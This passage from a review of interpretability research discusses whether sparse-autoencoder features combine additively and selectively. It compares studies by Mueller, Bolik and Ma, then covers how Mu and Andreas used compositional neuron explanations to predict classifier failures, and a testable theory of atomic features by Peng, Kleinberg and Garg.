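The steering directions act at 16 different layers, so the effects of earlier ones pass through many nonlinear steps before later ones take effect. Accuracy also depends on thresholds, so two directions may each be too weak to change an answer but strong enough together, which an additive model can't predict. Features that combine simply in one kind of test may therefore not do so in another. The results came from only one model and one set of directions.

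Good reconstruction does not guarantee that features' effects are additive either. Across six SAEs trained at the same place in Gemma-3 1B, Ma and colleagues counted how often the additive model predicted a change in the wrong direction. These errors were more common on prompts with a high SAR (correlations of 0.27 to 0.43) but only weakly correlated with reconstruction error (−0.11 to −0.01).

### Why the results are compatible

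These three studies might seem to disagree about whether features combine simply, but they tested different properties.

| Study | What changes | What gives the score | Property tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller and colleagues | one or two features | probes on the last layer | selectivity and non-interaction |
| Bolik and colleagues | the words in the prompt | the set of active features | stable feature sets |
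| Ma and colleagues | subsets of 16 features | the model's output | non-interaction |

Features can have additive effects without being selective, as in the example of science and sentiment. Features that look selective when tested alone can also interact when steered together. For example, steering "red" might affect only colour and steering "cube" only shape, but steering both might affect colour much less than steering "red" alone.

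Ma and colleagues begin with whatever features a prompt activates, so they don't test whether a concept keeps the same features in new combinations. The features for "yellow shovel" could have perfectly additive effects even if half of those for "shovel" are missing. Someone who had studied "shovel" alone would then know how to combine the features but not which ones to combine, and predicting what a model will do with a new combination from its parts requires both. Selectivity matters most for control, since a feature with known side effects can still be useful for prediction.

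The two tests of non-interaction also differ in difficulty. Adding the effects of two features on a last-layer probe is easier than predicting an output from any subset of 16, so it is not surprising that Mueller and colleagues found almost no interaction, while Ma and colleagues found small but consistent amounts.

### Predicting failures from features

Researchers can also use identified features to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, did this with individual neurons. They described each neuron by a logical formula that combined labelled concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They scored each formula by how much the places where it was true overlapped with the places where the neuron was highly active, using the same measure as in the shovel example. To find formulas, they started with single concepts, kept the ten best formulas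 at each step, and extended them with further concepts.

For one neuron in a network trained to recognise scenes, the overlap with the neuron's activity was 0.14 for "water", 0.15 for "water OR river", and 0.16 for "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Another neuron looked like a bullring detector when only single concepts were allowed, but a longer formula showed it responded to sports grounds in general, except football fields. Allowing up to ten concepts raised the average overlap across neurons from 0.059 to 0.099, a large relative improvement, but the formulas still matched the neurons' activity rather loosely. In a random sample of 128 neurons, the researchers judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated ones.

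Mu and Andreas then used the formulas to find ways to make the network fail. The neuron for water that isn't blue contributed strongly to the answer "swimming hole", so the network should be less likely to give this answer if the water is blue. When they made the water in a picture blue, the answer changed to "grotto". Other networks trained on the same photographs made the same mistake, which suggests that the bias came from the data. Another neuron contributed to "clean room" but also detected ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor shifted the network towards "clean room", though this did not work on the other networks.

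The researchers found similar weaknesses in a network that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. One neuron responded to the word "nobody" in the second sentence and made the answer "contradiction" more likely. Given "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen", the network correctly predicted that "The ladies are cooking" follows. When they changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which could be true or false, the network labelled it a contradiction.

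These predictions are more convincing than a high overlap score, because a wrong description of the neuron could easily have predicted a failure that didn't happen. Each is a behavioural test that changes only the input, but the idea for it came from feature identification. The examples were chosen by hand, so they don't show how often such predictions succeed. Mu and Andreas warn against treating a formula as proof that a network uses a concept, or the lack of one as proof that it doesn't. "Compositional" in their title describes the explanations rather than the network. A network can have a neuron that matches "water AND NOT blue" without having separate, reusable representations of "water" and "blue", and several of the failures came from crude shortcuts.

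### A testable theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that SAEs do find stable parts, which many researchers doubt because of the problems with splitting and absorption. They derive predictions that could have turned out to be wrong. They assume that a model builds every representation by adding up a few directions from a large fixed set, the atoms. They prove that if inputs combine the atoms in enough different ways, no smaller set can describe every representation exactly without sometimes using at least twice as many directions for one input. They also prove that larger SAEs should recover more of the atoms, beginning with the most common, provided that the number of active features is limited appropriately and the atoms do not always occur together in the data.

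The theory makes three predictions, which Peng and colleagues tested on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, using SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features:

- Many features in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 features had a close match in all five larger sizes.
- SAEs trained on different texts should share features. Between 26% and 59% of their features matched, compared with at most 15% of the directions from principal component analysis.
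- Large enough SAEs should contain both general and specific features. On words' first letters, places and species, average recovery at every level of generality was best with 65,536 or 131,072 features.

The third prediction conflicts with the idea that features keep splitting indefinitely. In one of the models, the feature for words starting with "a" became less reliable as the SAE grew, but recovered at larger sizes. In the SAE with 2,048 features, it was active on only 24% of words starting with "ab", because a more specific feature was active instead. The more specific feature's direction was mostly "ab" but included some of the general "a" direction, which is what absorption would produce. The dip in reliability disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active features per input as the largest ones.

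Chanin and colleagues had concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity was unlikely to solve absorption. The two results are hard to compare because Chanin and colleagues studied activations inside language models at single words, while Peng and colleagues used larger SAEs and vectors for whole texts. Their theory also allows a specific concept to be more strongly active than the general one it implies, which rules out some of the solutions that cause absorption.

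The first two predictions are not very precise. The theorems guarantee that some features will persist, but how many depends on constants that nobody has calculated, so a result of 40% would also have been compatible with them. The threshold for a match was a cosine similarity of 0.7, which allows two directions to differ by about 45 degrees. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts, although common properties also account for more of the variance that SAEs are trained to reconstruct. Peng and colleagues compared features with one another and with labelled texts, but did not intervene on any of them. Their results make it more plausible that SAEs can find the same parts repeatedly, but do not establish whether the effects of those parts on a model's output add together.
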